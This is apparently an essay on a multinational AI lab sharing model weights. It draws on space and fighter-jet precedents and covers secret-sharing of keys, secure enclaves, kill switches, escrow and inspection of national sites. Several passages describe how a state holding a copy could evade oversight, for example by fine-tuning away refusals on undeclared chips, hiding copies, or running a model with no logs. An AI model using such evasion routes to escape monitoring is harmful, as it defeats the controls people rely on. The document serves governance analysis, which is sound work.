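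But Venditti also lists the contracts Europe hoped to win, the wish to break an American monopoly, and national prestige, which mattered especially to France. The French government had thought a launcher essential before NASA set any conditions. Britain faced the same American terms but preferred American rockets because they were cheaper.

In their plans of December 1971, European space officials set out how much extra they would pay for independence. They gave European rockets priority if these cost no more than 125% of the price of a comparable foreign rocket. If the United States refused a launch, they would pay whatever the European one cost. Members of a joint lab might find a similar figure useful in deciding how much to spend on a national model as a backup.

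The condition on Symphonie protected Intelsat's business more than anyone's security. The host of a joint lab might similarly let members use the model for research but not for services that compete with the host's companies. Members would probably resent this more than a restriction on cyberattacks, because the host would gain from it at their expense.

### Japan's licence to build rockets

Japan got a much better offer. In July 1969 the United States agreed to let American companies sell it the technology for building its own rockets and communications satellites. The text, in JAXA's *The exchange of notes in concerning the Cooperation Space Exploitation* (1969), limits the technology to peaceful uses and requires the satellites to be compatible with Intelsat's aims. Japan also had to do what its laws allowed to keep the technology, and any rocket or satellite made with it, from third countries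 unless both governments agreed to a transfer. A treaty on weights would also need to cover models derived from the joint model, because a member could otherwise distil it and give the result away.

The United States had its own reasons for helping Japan build rockets. *Analysis of the Legal and Political Background to Cooperation* (Sato and Takaya, 2000) describes a long argument in Washington over the plan. The government's arms-control agency thought Japan could turn its own solid-fuel rockets into nuclear missiles within three years, whatever the United States did. If American companies helped it build liquid-fuel rockets, which are less suitable for missiles, Japan might put less effort into solid fuel and the United States would gain some influence. NASA and the Defense Department opposed the plan, and NASA worried that the technology might end up in China. The State Department won,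 with support from companies that expected to profit. The agreement left out re-entry technology, which helps a warhead survive its return through the atmosphere.

The agreement covered technology "up to the level of" an American rocket called Thor-Delta, but it did not say which version, and the manufacturer kept improving the rocket. The United States meant the simplest version that could lift a 130-kilogram satellite into geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Japan expected to keep up with the improvements, and in 1972 it asked for help in raising the limit to 350 kilograms. The Americans replied at the end of 1973 that they would sell the finished parts but not the technology behind them, and that they would charge extra to recover some of their research costs.

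*National Security Decision Memorandum 306* (Kissinger, 1975) limited further transfers under the agreement to the technology in use in 1969. Japan would also need American approval to launch satellites for anyone else. Kissinger asked officials to find a way to tell the Japanese this while upsetting them as little as possible.

A copy claim could go wrong in the same way. If a treaty promises each member "the model" without mentioning later versions, the host can keep its promise by sending just the first version, and the members would not find this out until they asked for the second.

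Japan took 25 years to replace the American technology, piece by piece. JAXA's *H-I Launch Vehicle* reports that the H-I rocket, in use from 1986, kept the first stage of an earlier model made with American help but had a Japanese second-stage engine and guidance system. Its successor, the H-II, used Japanese technology in every stage, according to JAXA's *H-II Launch Vehicle*. The H-II cost $2.4 billion to develop and first flew in February 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *Made-in-Japan Rocket Blasts Off* (1994) reports that analysts thought it too expensive to win many customers.

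Sato, who worked for Japan's space agency, and Takaya consider the agreement a success for both countries. They agree with the historian John Logsdon that Japan would have progressed much more slowly without it. The licence gave Japan the skills to build a rival, and Sato and Takaya write that the American limits made Japanese officials realise they would have to develop the next technologies themselves.

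### Britain leaves Galileo

A member state that leaves the EU can lose its role in joint programmes, as Britain did with Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Galileo has an open signal, which anyone with a suitable phone can use, and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, for armed forces, police and other users that governments authorise. The encrypted signal is meant to keep working when someone jams or fakes the open one. As an EU member, Britain put about £1.2 billion into Galileo, and a company in Surrey assembled the navigation equipment for most of the satellites.

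Under EU rules from 2011, member states have a right to the secure signal, while other countries must negotiate for it. Britain was a member when the EU adopted these rules. In 2018, after Britain had voted to leave, the European Commission said that Britain could seek an agreement to use the signal, but that British companies could no longer work on its most sensitive parts. The EU also moved a backup security centre from Britain to Spain.

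Britain argued that its armed forces could not depend on a signal whose security it could not check for itself. In November 2018 Theresa May, the prime minister, announced that they would not use it. Her government did not try to get the £1.2 billion back. It had already budgeted £92 million to study a British system that might have cost £3–5 billion to build, but a later government dropped the plan in 2020.

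The EU applied its existing rules for non-members to Britain, so it did not have to invent a punishment or break a promise. A government that joins a joint lab should therefore read the lab's rules for non-members carefully, because they may one day apply to it.

When Britain left the EU, its engineers still knew how to build much of Galileo, but the EU kept control of the satellites and the encryption keys. If Galileo had been an AI model and Britain had held a copy of the weights, Britain would have left with a working system.

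### The F-35's source code

The F-35, a combat aircraft made by the American company Lockheed Martin, is the closest of these cases to a joint AI model, because every partner depends on software that one state controls. Eight countries joined the United States in paying to develop the aircraft, which carries about 8 million lines of code.

| Tier | Partners | Approximate contribution to development |
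|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | $2 billion |
| 2 | Italy, the Netherlands | $1 billion and $800 million |
| 3 | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway, Turkey | $125–200 million each |

Partners in the higher tiers had more influence over what the aircraft should be able to do. Companies competed for the work, as they had at Intelsat, but this time Britain did well. Its companies make about 15% of each aircraft by value.

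Britain also wanted the source code, the readable instructions that programmers need to change software safely. With it, the British could add their own weapons and fix problems without asking Lockheed Martin. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister responsible for buying military equipment, told American senators that Britain would not buy the aircraft unless it got the technology to operate them independently. Two months later President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced an agreement that Britain would be able to use, maintain and upgrade its F-35s with "operational sovereignty". Britain joined the production phase that December.

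The announcement did not specify how Britain would get the promised result. In November 2009 an American official on the programme told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code, and that the United States would instead change the software itself and send out updates. Britain stayed in the programme and has flown combat missions with the aircraft, so it evidently found the arrangement tolerable. But it has had to wait for its own weapons, and by 2025 it did not expect to have the European Meteor missile on its F-35s until the early 2030s. Delays to the whole programme are partly to blame, and testing would have been necessary even if Britain had the source code.

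Partners can change one important part of the software, the mission data that help each aircraft recognise the radars and missiles of a particular region. Britain and Australia prepare theirs in a shared laboratory, but it is on an American air base in Florida. A joint AI lab would offer something similar if it let members fine-tune the model only on the lab's own machines.

Israel got more freedom than Britain to modify and maintain its F-35s, although it was not one of the eight partners and paid very little towards development. It arranged to add its own electronic-warfare equipment, communications and weapons, and to do more of its own maintenance. It also has an aircraft set aside for testing its changes. Like Britain, it did not get the full source code, and its systems work alongside the American software. Israel's close relationship with Washington and its experience in modifying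 American aircraft seem to have mattered more than its formal tier in the programme. The host of a joint lab could likewise make special arrangements outside the treaty.

When the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme, Turkey kept only what its companies had learned. It had helped pay for development, planned to buy about 100 aircraft and made more than 900 different parts. In July 2019 it began to receive the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. The United States removed it within days, saying that the Russians could use the system to learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey already formally owned a few F-35s, but they were still in the United States, where its pilots were training, and they never went to Turkey. Turkey said it had paid about $1.4 billion.

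Removing Turkey was expensive for the other partners too, because they had to find new suppliers. The United States removed it anyway, and Turkish companies kept delivering some parts for years afterwards. A member that supplies a joint lab with chips or data should not assume that its contribution will protect it in a serious security dispute.

The aircraft's location mattered a great deal. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution and kept some flying for decades without American support. Those aircraft were already in Iran, whereas Turkey had a legal claim to aircraft in another country. A model's weights would be easier to maintain than an old fighter because they need no spare parts, though the chips that run them eventually need replacing.

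A copy of the weights would also give a member more than F-35 partners get with the aircraft. An F-35 contains a working copy of the software, but the owner cannot do much to change it without the source code. A government that has the weights in readable form can fine-tune the model. A lab that wanted to copy the F-35 arrangement would therefore need a way to let members run the weights without reading them.

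### Which of the rivals already existed?

Partners in these programmes could commonly use the technology without learning how it was designed, as with black-box centrifuges. Most partners accepted this, though they often had no better offer. Several countries responded to a refusal by putting money into their own programmes. Most of those programmes had started before the refusal, so they are weak evidence that exclusion creates rivals.

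| Country | What it could not get | Its own programme | Had work begun before the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and West Germany | American launches for commercial satellites | Ariane | Yes, on earlier European rockets |
| Japan | American rocket technology newer than 1969 | H-I and H-II | Yes, on its own rockets |
| China | A place on the International Space Station | Tiangong space station | Yes, its leaders approved a station in 1992 |
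| Britain | Work on Galileo's secure signal | A British navigation system | No, and it dropped the plan |
| Turkey | The F-35 | Kaan fighter | Yes, several years earlier |

China was planning its own space station before the international one existed, so the programme did not begin as a response to the 2011 American law that largely barred NASA from working with China. The station opened in 2021. A refusal to cooperate seems more likely to strengthen a programme that a country already has than to start one. If members lost access to a joint model, France might build its own because it has Mistral, but most others would have little to build on.

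The F-35 offers a fairer comparison, because the United States refused to give any of the eight partners the source code. Britain and Italy are now developing a new fighter with Japan, and Turkey is developing its own, the Kaan. As of 2025 the other five had no fighter programme of their own. The refusal applied to all eight, so it cannot explain this difference, and the size of each country's aircraft industry probably explains more.

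Five rows are also too few to show how often exclusion leads to a rival, and they are not a random sample. Historians write about Ariane because it succeeded and because the governments quarrelled over it. A country that accepted its partner's terms without complaint leaves them little to study. These cases also cannot show whether more generous sharing would have prevented the rivals. Japan built a competitor even though it had received the designs for a rocket that other countries could only pay to use.

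## Can a state hold a copy that it cannot use alone?

A joint lab could give each member a copy of the model that it cannot use alone by encrypting the weights before sending them out. Members of the F-35 programme accept a similar limit, since they fly an aircraft whose software they cannot change. Each member of the lab would store a 2-terabyte file that is unusable without the key, and whoever held the key would decide when the member could run the model. The lab could keep the key, the members could hold it jointly, or an outsider could keep it for emergencies.

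### Dividing a key

Encryption replaces a large secret, the model's weights, with a small one, the key. A program scrambles the weights with the key, typically a random number of 256 binary digits, and only someone with the key can unscramble them. There are about 10⁷⁷ such numbers, far too many to try.

Under split custody, each member holds a piece of the key, and the pieces work only if enough members combine them. Cutting the key into strings of digits would be a poor way to split it, because each string would reveal part of the key and a majority of the members could not use it without the others' strings.

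Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, solved the problem with school geometry. Two points determine a straight line, but any number of lines pass through a single point. The secret can be the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. Each member receives a different point elsewhere on the line, so recovering the secret takes at least two members.

Suppose that the secret is 7 and that any two of three members should be able to recover it. The calculation is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts, so 13 becomes 2. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3:

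f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

| Member | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | f(1) = 10 | 10 |
| B | f(2) = 13 | 2 |
| C | f(3) = 16 | 5 |

A and B subtract their shares to get the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from A's point gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. B and C get a slope of 5 − 2 = 3, and two steps back from B's point give 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. A and C are two steps apart, and their shares differ by 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11. Half of that is the slope, 3, so they also get 7.

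A learns nothing about the secret from its share alone. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10. If it were 1, the slope would have to be 9, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and since the slope was random, all 11 are equally likely, so no amount of computing power would help A narrow them down. This works only because the scheme uses remainders. In ordinary arithmetic with positive slopes, A would know that the secret was less than 10.

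### Six of nine

The same method works for the two-thirds rule in Forethought's plan for nine founding members. Two-thirds of nine is six, and six points determine a curve of the fifth degree:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The lab picks the five coefficients at random, works modulo a prime number larger than any possible key, and gives each founder one point. Any six founders can then recover the key, but five cannot, so any four can block recovery by refusing. Doing this with padlocks on a vault would take 126 locks, and each founder would carry 56 keys.

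Five of the founders (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance, but together they would be one share short of decrypting the weights. The other four (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea) are in the plan because of their role in making chips, and together they could block decryption. The United States could not decrypt the weights alone or stop the other eight from doing so.

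If the United States insisted on a veto, the lab could give it extra shares of the decryption key, much as Shamir suggested giving a company's president three. Suppose the United States held four shares, the other eight founders held one each, and decryption required nine of the twelve. The other founders could not decrypt the copy without the United States, which would still need five of them.

Split custody makes stored weights much harder to steal. Suppose again that each holder has an independent 2% risk of theft a year. The chance that a thief gets the model in a given year is 16.6% if there are nine full copies, but about 1 in 200 million if there are nine shares and the thief needs six of them. The members could also lose the model by losing four shares, and the chance of that is about 1 in 54,000 if each share has a 2% risk of loss.

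A thief could collect shares over time, and the chance of getting six would rise to about 1 in 500 over ten years. Shamir proposed replacing the shares regularly by drawing a new random curve through the same secret. Old shares don't fit the new curve, so a thief would have to steal six from the same set. With new shares every year, the ten-year risk falls to about 1 in 20 million.

Issuing new shares also lets the remaining members cut off an expelled state. If they leave it out of the new set and destroy their own old shares, its share becomes useless and it cannot decrypt its copy of the model.

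Split custody already protects the key used to authenticate the top level of the internet's address system. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), seven outsiders each hold a share of a second key, which protects the backups, and five of them are needed to restore that second key. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share. Another seven outsiders hold credentials for the device that makes the signatures, and three of them must be present to activate it. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists past holders from Brazil, Canada, Nepal and the United States.

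### After the sixth member agrees

Once six founders have combined their shares, someone has to decrypt the file and load the weights onto chips, where they stay in memory while the model runs. Whoever controls those chips can copy the weights and will not need the other members' agreement again.

The main weakness of split custody is that the weights are readable in memory while the model is in use. Half of the computing power in Forethought's plan is on American territory, so the United States would probably have decrypted weights within reach from the first day of service. It might have them earlier, because the weights are also readable during ordinary training. The divided key would then protect only the stored copies.

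IANA's key doesn't have this problem because it is used inside a sealed device and leaves it only in encrypted form. The device makes signatures that remain valid for up to 21 days, and the outsiders have to stay while the device is active. A frontier model has to run all day on many chips, so a committee can't be present the whole time it is in use.

One way around this would be never to assemble the full model. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed that each party hold some of the weights. They measured how much training a party with only part of a model would need to restore the model's original performance. The amount depended less on how many weights were missing than on their type and position. They concluded that splitting might be feasible in some settings where training is very expensive.

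Using a divided model would be slow, however. If the layers were spread over nine countries from Germany to New Zealand, the calculation for each new word would have to pass through all nine. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a 40,000-kilometre circuit takes at least 0.2 seconds. A reasoning model that works through 10,000 words before it answers would need:

10,000 × 0.2 seconds = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

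Cryptographic methods can also let several parties run a calculation on numbers that none of them can read, but these methods need far more computation than running the model normally. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists their use for shared control of a model as something researchers still have to demonstrate.

### Running the model in a locked box

A simpler way to put the model on a member's soil is for the lab to run its own data centre there and reserve the chips for that member. The reserved chips would protect the member from other countries' demand, and the member's questions could stay inside its borders. But the lab could still end the service from abroad, and its staff would have to keep the local police from obtaining the weights.

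A secure enclave is supposed to protect the weights without relying on the staff. It works roughly as follows:

1. The member starts the machine in a protected mode, in which the hardware encrypts the model's data with keys that the machine's operator never sees.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called remote attestation.
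3. The lab checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has approved.
4. If they match, the lab sends the key to the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

The member can then query the model but cannot read the weights. The members could also combine this with split custody by sending six shares directly to the enclave, which would assemble the key where no person could see it.

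Enclaves would also solve some problems with ordinary copies. The approved software can include the lab's filters, and the member could not remove them without changing the software's fingerprint and losing access to the key. The lab can let the member fine-tune the model inside the enclave, within limits set by the same software.

Enclaves would help the member too. Scher and Thiergart suggest using them to check that the same code and weights run during a test and in normal service, which a member with central access cannot do for itself. Enclaves can also hide the member's questions. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), the Canadian developer Cohere began offering a service in September 2026 that prevents even Cohere from seeing what customers send. Cohere also plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log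 or leak data. Such checks matter because attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is correct, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one enclave design, points out.

Companies already put valuable models on other people's premises in this way. IT-Online reports that Google has offered its Gemini models on customers' sites, inside enclaves on chips from the American company NVIDIA. An open standard for locking weights to approved hardware appeared in September, but *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

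### Speed and size

Enclaves no longer slow a model down much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a speed loss of 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares models running with and without protection on a server with eight newer chips. The loss was 1% to 3% with well-tuned software but 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the result. NVIDIA, which also has an interest, similarly reports up to 98% of normal speed.

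For a national site that would otherwise need 1,000 chips, the difference is large:

With a 3% loss: 1,000 ÷ 0.97 = 1,031 chips

With a 35% loss: 1,000 ÷ 0.65 = 1,538 chips

A member with good engineers could therefore get the protection with about 30 extra chips, while one that installed standard software would need more than 500.

Until recently, size was a bigger obstacle than speed. Each chip in the 2026 test had 183 gigabytes of usable memory:

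8 × 183 = 1,464 gigabytes

The 2-terabyte example model would not fit unless the lab compressed it. Spreading it over two servers would be awkward, because protected mode blocks the fast route for moving data between servers. NVIDIA's next generation removes this limit for running a model. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA announced a 72-chip rack at the CES 2026 trade show that encrypts every connection between the chips. NVIDIA now lists the rack as available. At ten chips per instance, one rack could run seven instances of the example model.

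Training inside enclaves is harder. Asad and Grunseid found a loss of about 10% to 13% on a single server, but frontier training uses thousands of servers that constantly exchange data. A joint lab that wanted to keep the weights from its host during training could not assume that the technology would work at that scale.

### The owner of the building

Enclaves are much weaker at protecting secrets, which the speed tests did not examine. Researchers showed in 2024 and 2025 that someone with physical access to a running machine can defeat current designs. *C8s* (2026), a design for running software in enclaves, therefore assumes that whoever houses the machine will not attack the hardware.

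The weakness is partly deliberate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a trend towards enclaves that reduce speed very little, even if this means giving up resistance to physical attack. That suits a company renting machines from a large cloud provider, because the provider would lose its customers if its technicians were caught stealing from them. A member state, however, would keep the machine in its own building, under its own guard, and would have an intelligence agency that might want the weights. Enclaves therefore give the lab the least protection against the member state, which is the party it most needs them to restrain.

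Attestation would not reveal such an attack either. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that attestation gives no details about a machine's surroundings. The lab would see a valid signature whether the machine was in a guarded data center or on an intelligence agency's workbench.

Better hardware may help. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by well-resourced states. They describe a security processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering, and thought that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked enclaves fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance among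 ways to improve AI security.

Until such hardware exists, the lab could put its own guards and cameras around the machines, as American troops guard the US nuclear bombs in Europe. That would deter a member state from opening the machines in peacetime, but the site would then be largely outside that state's control, even though it was on its soil.

The member also has reason to be wary of enclaves, because the lab trusts a chip's signature on the strength of the manufacturer vouching for the chip's secret key. NVIDIA is American, so a European government that wanted protection from Washington would be relying on a signature that Washington might order NVIDIA to stop recognising.

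The lab can also refuse the key the next time a machine restarts. It could reassure the member by issuing permission for a fixed period, during which the enclave could restart without further approval. If the lab renewed a 30-day permission every night and then stopped, the member would still have almost a month of service. That would have outlasted the 19-day American cut-off in June 2026. But a member that was misusing the model could also continue for that long, so the other members would probably argue for a shorter period.

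### A switch for every founder

A renewable permission is also a kind of off-switch, because the model stops when the permission lapses. Forethought proposes a similar check on the host, giving the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches for the data centres.

A switch that cuts the power would be of limited use, because the host's engineers could rewire the building. A better switch would stop the chips from working unless they regularly received signed permission from abroad. Even that would work only while the weights were inside enclaves, because a host that had already copied them out could run the model on other machines.

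The members would have to decide how many of them it took to stop the model. If any one of nine could do so, and each had a 5% chance per year of using the switch by mistake or to gain an advantage, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be:

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

If four members had to act together, the chance would be about 0.06%, assuming they decided independently. Governments often act in blocs, so the real figure would be higher. But a switch that any single member could use would also give each government strong leverage in ordinary disputes. A government angry about fishing rights, for example, could threaten to shut down everyone's model.

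An off-switch gives the host a reason not to cut members off, because a host that denied the model to enough members could lose it too. It does not restore service to a member that has been cut off. If one member could trigger the switch, the excluded member could act alone, but under a four-member rule it would have to find three others willing to lose the model on its behalf.

Every member would need to trust the mechanism, and there is an encouraging precedent for sharing the design of one. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for the coded locks on its nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Both sides benefited from preventing accidental detonations, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons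 information. A joint lab could likewise let every member inspect the design of the switch without showing anyone the weights.

### A sealed copy for emergencies

Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes ask it to deposit the source code with a third party, called an escrow agent, which releases the code if the supplier goes bankrupt. A joint lab could do the same with its weights. The agent would release a sealed copy if the lab closed or refused service to a member.

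Encryption makes it safer for member states to hold copies of the model. The members could store the encrypted file while the agent stored only the key, so that neither could run the model without the other. With each new version, the lab would send the members a new file and the agent a new key. Someone would have to check the deposits, since an encrypted file looks like random noise and might contain an old model or nothing at all. The agent could load each file into an enclave on its own premises and compare the copy's answers with the live model's.

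The hard part is deciding when to release the key. Closure is fairly easy to judge, because a vote to dissolve the lab is public. Denial of service is much harder to judge, because the lab might describe a cut-off as maintenance or a safety measure, and that might be true.

Neither the lab nor the host can judge the dispute, because it is about their conduct, and the member that wants the copy is not neutral either. Arbitrators could hear both sides, but Iran's dispute with France over Eurodif took 12 years, and a model is out of date within months. An emergency panel required to rule within a week would be more useful, if the parties had agreed on its members in advance.

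The rule could also be automatic. A neutral monitor could send the model a test question every hour on the member's behalf, and the agent would release the key after a set number of days without an answer. A 14-day rule would have released the weights on about 26 June 2026, five days before Fable 5 returned, while the American government still considered the model dangerous. A 30-day rule would not have released them. No one can take back a released copy, so the waiting period should probably be longer than most good-faith safety suspensions. The member would then need some other way to cope without the model for the first month.

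A third option is to let the founders decide by splitting the agent's key among them into nine shares, with six needed for release. The host could not block release alone, and the member that had lost access would have to persuade five others that it was right. The founders would know the politics better than any monitor, but they would also have to consider their own relations with the host.

### Which reasons need a full copy?

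In the table, split custody means the lab runs the model for everyone while the members store encrypted backups. The enclave column assumes hardware that the member cannot break, and such hardware does not yet exist. A "yes" under full copy also assumes the member has enough chips.

| Reason for wanting a copy | Central access | Guaranteed capacity on national soil | Enclave | Split custody | Escrow | Full copy |
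|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting through a short cut-off | No | No | Yes, until permission expires | With five other members | Unlikely | Yes |
| Getting through a long dispute | No | No | No | With five other members | If the judge agrees | Yes, with an ageing model |
| Keeping the model if the lab closes | No | No | No | With five other members | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping questions private | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
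| Knowing that the tested model is the one in use | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Examining the weights freely | No | No | Approved tests only | No | After release | Yes |
| Adapting the model | If the lab agrees | If the lab agrees | Within approved limits | If the lab agrees | After release | Yes, without limits |
| Something to show voters | No | Yes | Yes | Very little | Very little | Yes |

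A member with both an enclave and an escrow agreement would get most of what a copy offers. It could ask private questions, adapt the model for its courts and tax office, keep using the model during a short cut-off, and keep the model if the lab closed. Only full possession would let it examine and change the weights without anyone's approval, or keep running the model when the lab, the judge and most other members thought it should stop.

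The value of that last freedom depends on why the member has lost access. If it had used the model to attack a partner's hospitals, the others would be right to refuse to help, and a full copy would have left them unable to stop it. If the host were bullying it, five other members might well come to its aid. The worrying case is a small member in dispute with a host on which the others also depend, because they might privately agree with the small member and still withhold their shares.

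## What conditions can a treaty attach to a copy, and would they hold?

A member that doubts its partners would release their shares may insist on a working copy. The other members would then want a treaty that limits what that member does with the copy. Negotiators could start from the more than 20 agreements the United States has signed to supply other countries with reactors and nuclear fuel. According to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), American law requires a recipient without nuclear weapons to promise that it will accept permanent inspection, guard the material, keep it out of any military use, and get American consent before enriching it or passing it on.

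There is also a precedent for weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world, with an exception for companies based in 18 friendly countries and territories. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Negotiators could therefore borrow some of the rule's wording, but it provides no evidence of how well such conditions work.

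### Naming the holder and certifying the site

A treaty can give the copy to a government as a whole or to one licensed national operator. Naming the operator is safer because inspectors know which building and staff to check, whereas a copy that belongs to the whole government could be in any ministry. American chip export rules have moved the same way. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a July rule that gave the United Arab Emirates a better status as a country but limited advanced chips to organisations that the US government approves individually.

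The treaty should also cover the operator's owners, since a foreign investor could buy the operator after the lab delivers the weights. The 2025 rule dealt with this by excluding companies whose parent was based outside the listed countries. Inspectors could check ownership in company registers and compare the list of vetted staff with the site's access records.

The members also have to choose a security standard, such as RAND's SL4, and someone to certify that each site meets it. If each state certifies itself, the members are relying on the self-policing that failed in the Khan case. If the host certifies everyone, it can withhold a copy by failing a site. An outside body would be better, but none exists yet. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing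 of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a body could employ its own hackers to attack each site, and issue certificates that expire after a year because attackers keep improving.

A site has to be certified before it receives a copy. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which is about personal data hidden in models, treats sharing weights with a known partner as a release that can't be withdrawn, just like publishing them. Any judgement about the risk therefore depends on evidence gathered before delivery. If a site fails its second inspection, the lab can withhold the next model, but the site still has the current one.

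### What inspectors could count

Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to check what a data centre is doing. Inspectors can count the chips, install cameras, and require a register of what every chip has done. They can then re-run a sample of the declared jobs, in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. They can also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Belfield mentions another check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with undeclared work.

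How much these checks would catch depends on the size of the job. Take a national site with 1,000 chips:

1,000 × 24 × 365 = 8.76 million chip-hours a year

If inspectors could account for 99% of these chip-hours, which would be very good, 87,600 would still be unaccounted for. The table uses assumed figures for what a state might want to hide.

| Activity | Chip-hours | Share of the site's year |
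|---|---|---|
| Training away the refusals (10 chips for 10 hours) | 100 | 0.001% |
| Running one secret instance all year (10 chips) | 87,600 | 1% |
| Distilling a national model ($30 million at $3 per chip-hour) | 10 million | 114% |
| Training a frontier successor | 100 million | 1,142% |

Inspectors would almost certainly notice an attempt to train a successor or distil a national model at the site, but they could easily miss a round of fine-tuning or an instance used by the cyber agency all year. A state could also do these smaller jobs on ten undeclared chips in an office, which inspectors would not find by watching the declared site.

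A limit on fine-tuning is hard to enforce against a state that intends to break it, but it can still guide a state that intends to comply. US nuclear cooperation agreements require American consent before a recipient alters material "in form or content", but the United States can give this consent in advance. In 1988 it gave Japan consent for 30 years to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. A treaty on weights could similarly approve fine-tuning for court documents or a minority language in advance, and require a fresh decision for anything involving weapons or network security. Each member would register the cryptographic fingerprint of every version it used. Inspectors could check the files on its machines against the register and test whether the model still refused prohibited requests, at least in the versions they were shown.

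Inspectors would learn much more from logs of questions and answers, but many members want a copy so that nobody else can read those logs. As a compromise, the site could keep sealed logs that inspectors may open only after a serious accusation and a vote. But a state that planned to misuse the model would run it on a machine that kept no logs.

Inspection would be much harder for a model than for nuclear material. Before approving some kinds of nuclear reprocessing, American law requires officials to consider whether the United States would get "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the other state could turn the material into a bomb. A state that diverts a model can use it the same day, so even inspectors who discover every breach may do so too late.

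### Passing the model on

The treaty could ban onward transfer of the copy, allow it with the lab's consent, or list approved recipients in advance. It could also extend its conditions to models made from the copy, as the nuclear agreements extend theirs to anything the recipient makes with sensitive technology it received.

To check compliance, the lab could make tiny, harmless changes to the weights in each member's copy, so that it could trace a leaked file to a member. But the copies' fingerprints would no longer match, and the members would lose the easiest way to confirm that the lab had given everyone the same model. The marks also might not survive further training. The members would probably learn of most transfers from their intelligence agencies or from someone who talked.

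### Which versions, and who decides?

A member that wants independence will ask for every version on the day the lab finishes it. The other members may prefer to send only models that are, say, six months old. The delay would give the lab time to find out what a model can do before anyone else has it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also gave this as a reason for spreading American models in stages. But if open-weight models remain about four months behind the frontier, a six-month-old copy is worth little to a member willing to use them.

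The treaty could instead allow copies only of models below a danger threshold, but whoever sets the threshold could stop deliveries by lowering it. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that their lab agree in advance which capabilities would trigger tighter rules. An independent tester could decide whether a model has them. The lab also needs checking, because it could send members a weaker model than the one it serves. Members could check for this by running the same tests on both.

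A vote to release a version is easy to verify, because inspectors can compare the lab's delivery records with the minutes. Choosing the voting rule is harder, because unanimity lets any member block everyone's copies, while a simple majority may overrule the members most worried about theft. Forethought would apply its two-thirds rule to enforcement as well as to releasing weights, so the United States could block any penalty, including one against itself. A treaty could bar the accused state from voting so that it cannot block its own penalty.

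### Why nobody can prove deletion

When a member leaves or breaks the rules, the others will want its copy of the model back. The United States can demand the return of nuclear material and equipment it has supplied if the recipient tests a bomb or ends international inspections. Returned fuel helps inspectors work out what the state has kept, but a returned disk of weights does not, because the state could have copied it first.

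Copying the 2-terabyte example model to an ordinary hard disk at 200 megabytes a second takes less than three hours:

2 × 10¹² ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 10,000 seconds

A state that has had unsupervised access to the weights for one evening could have made a second copy and hidden it. It can wipe the machines in front of inspectors, but this proves only that those machines are empty. To prove that no other copy exists, it would have to account for every disk that could have received one since the day of delivery. Even an honest government may be unable to prove this, because it cannot be certain that none of its own staff kept a copy.

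Cryptography does not solve the problem. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) discusses proofs that a developer has removed someone's data from a model. These proofs do not reveal the model's weights, but they cannot show that the developer has deployed the corrected model. Proving deletion of a whole model would be harder still, because a proof about one file cannot rule out a secret copy.

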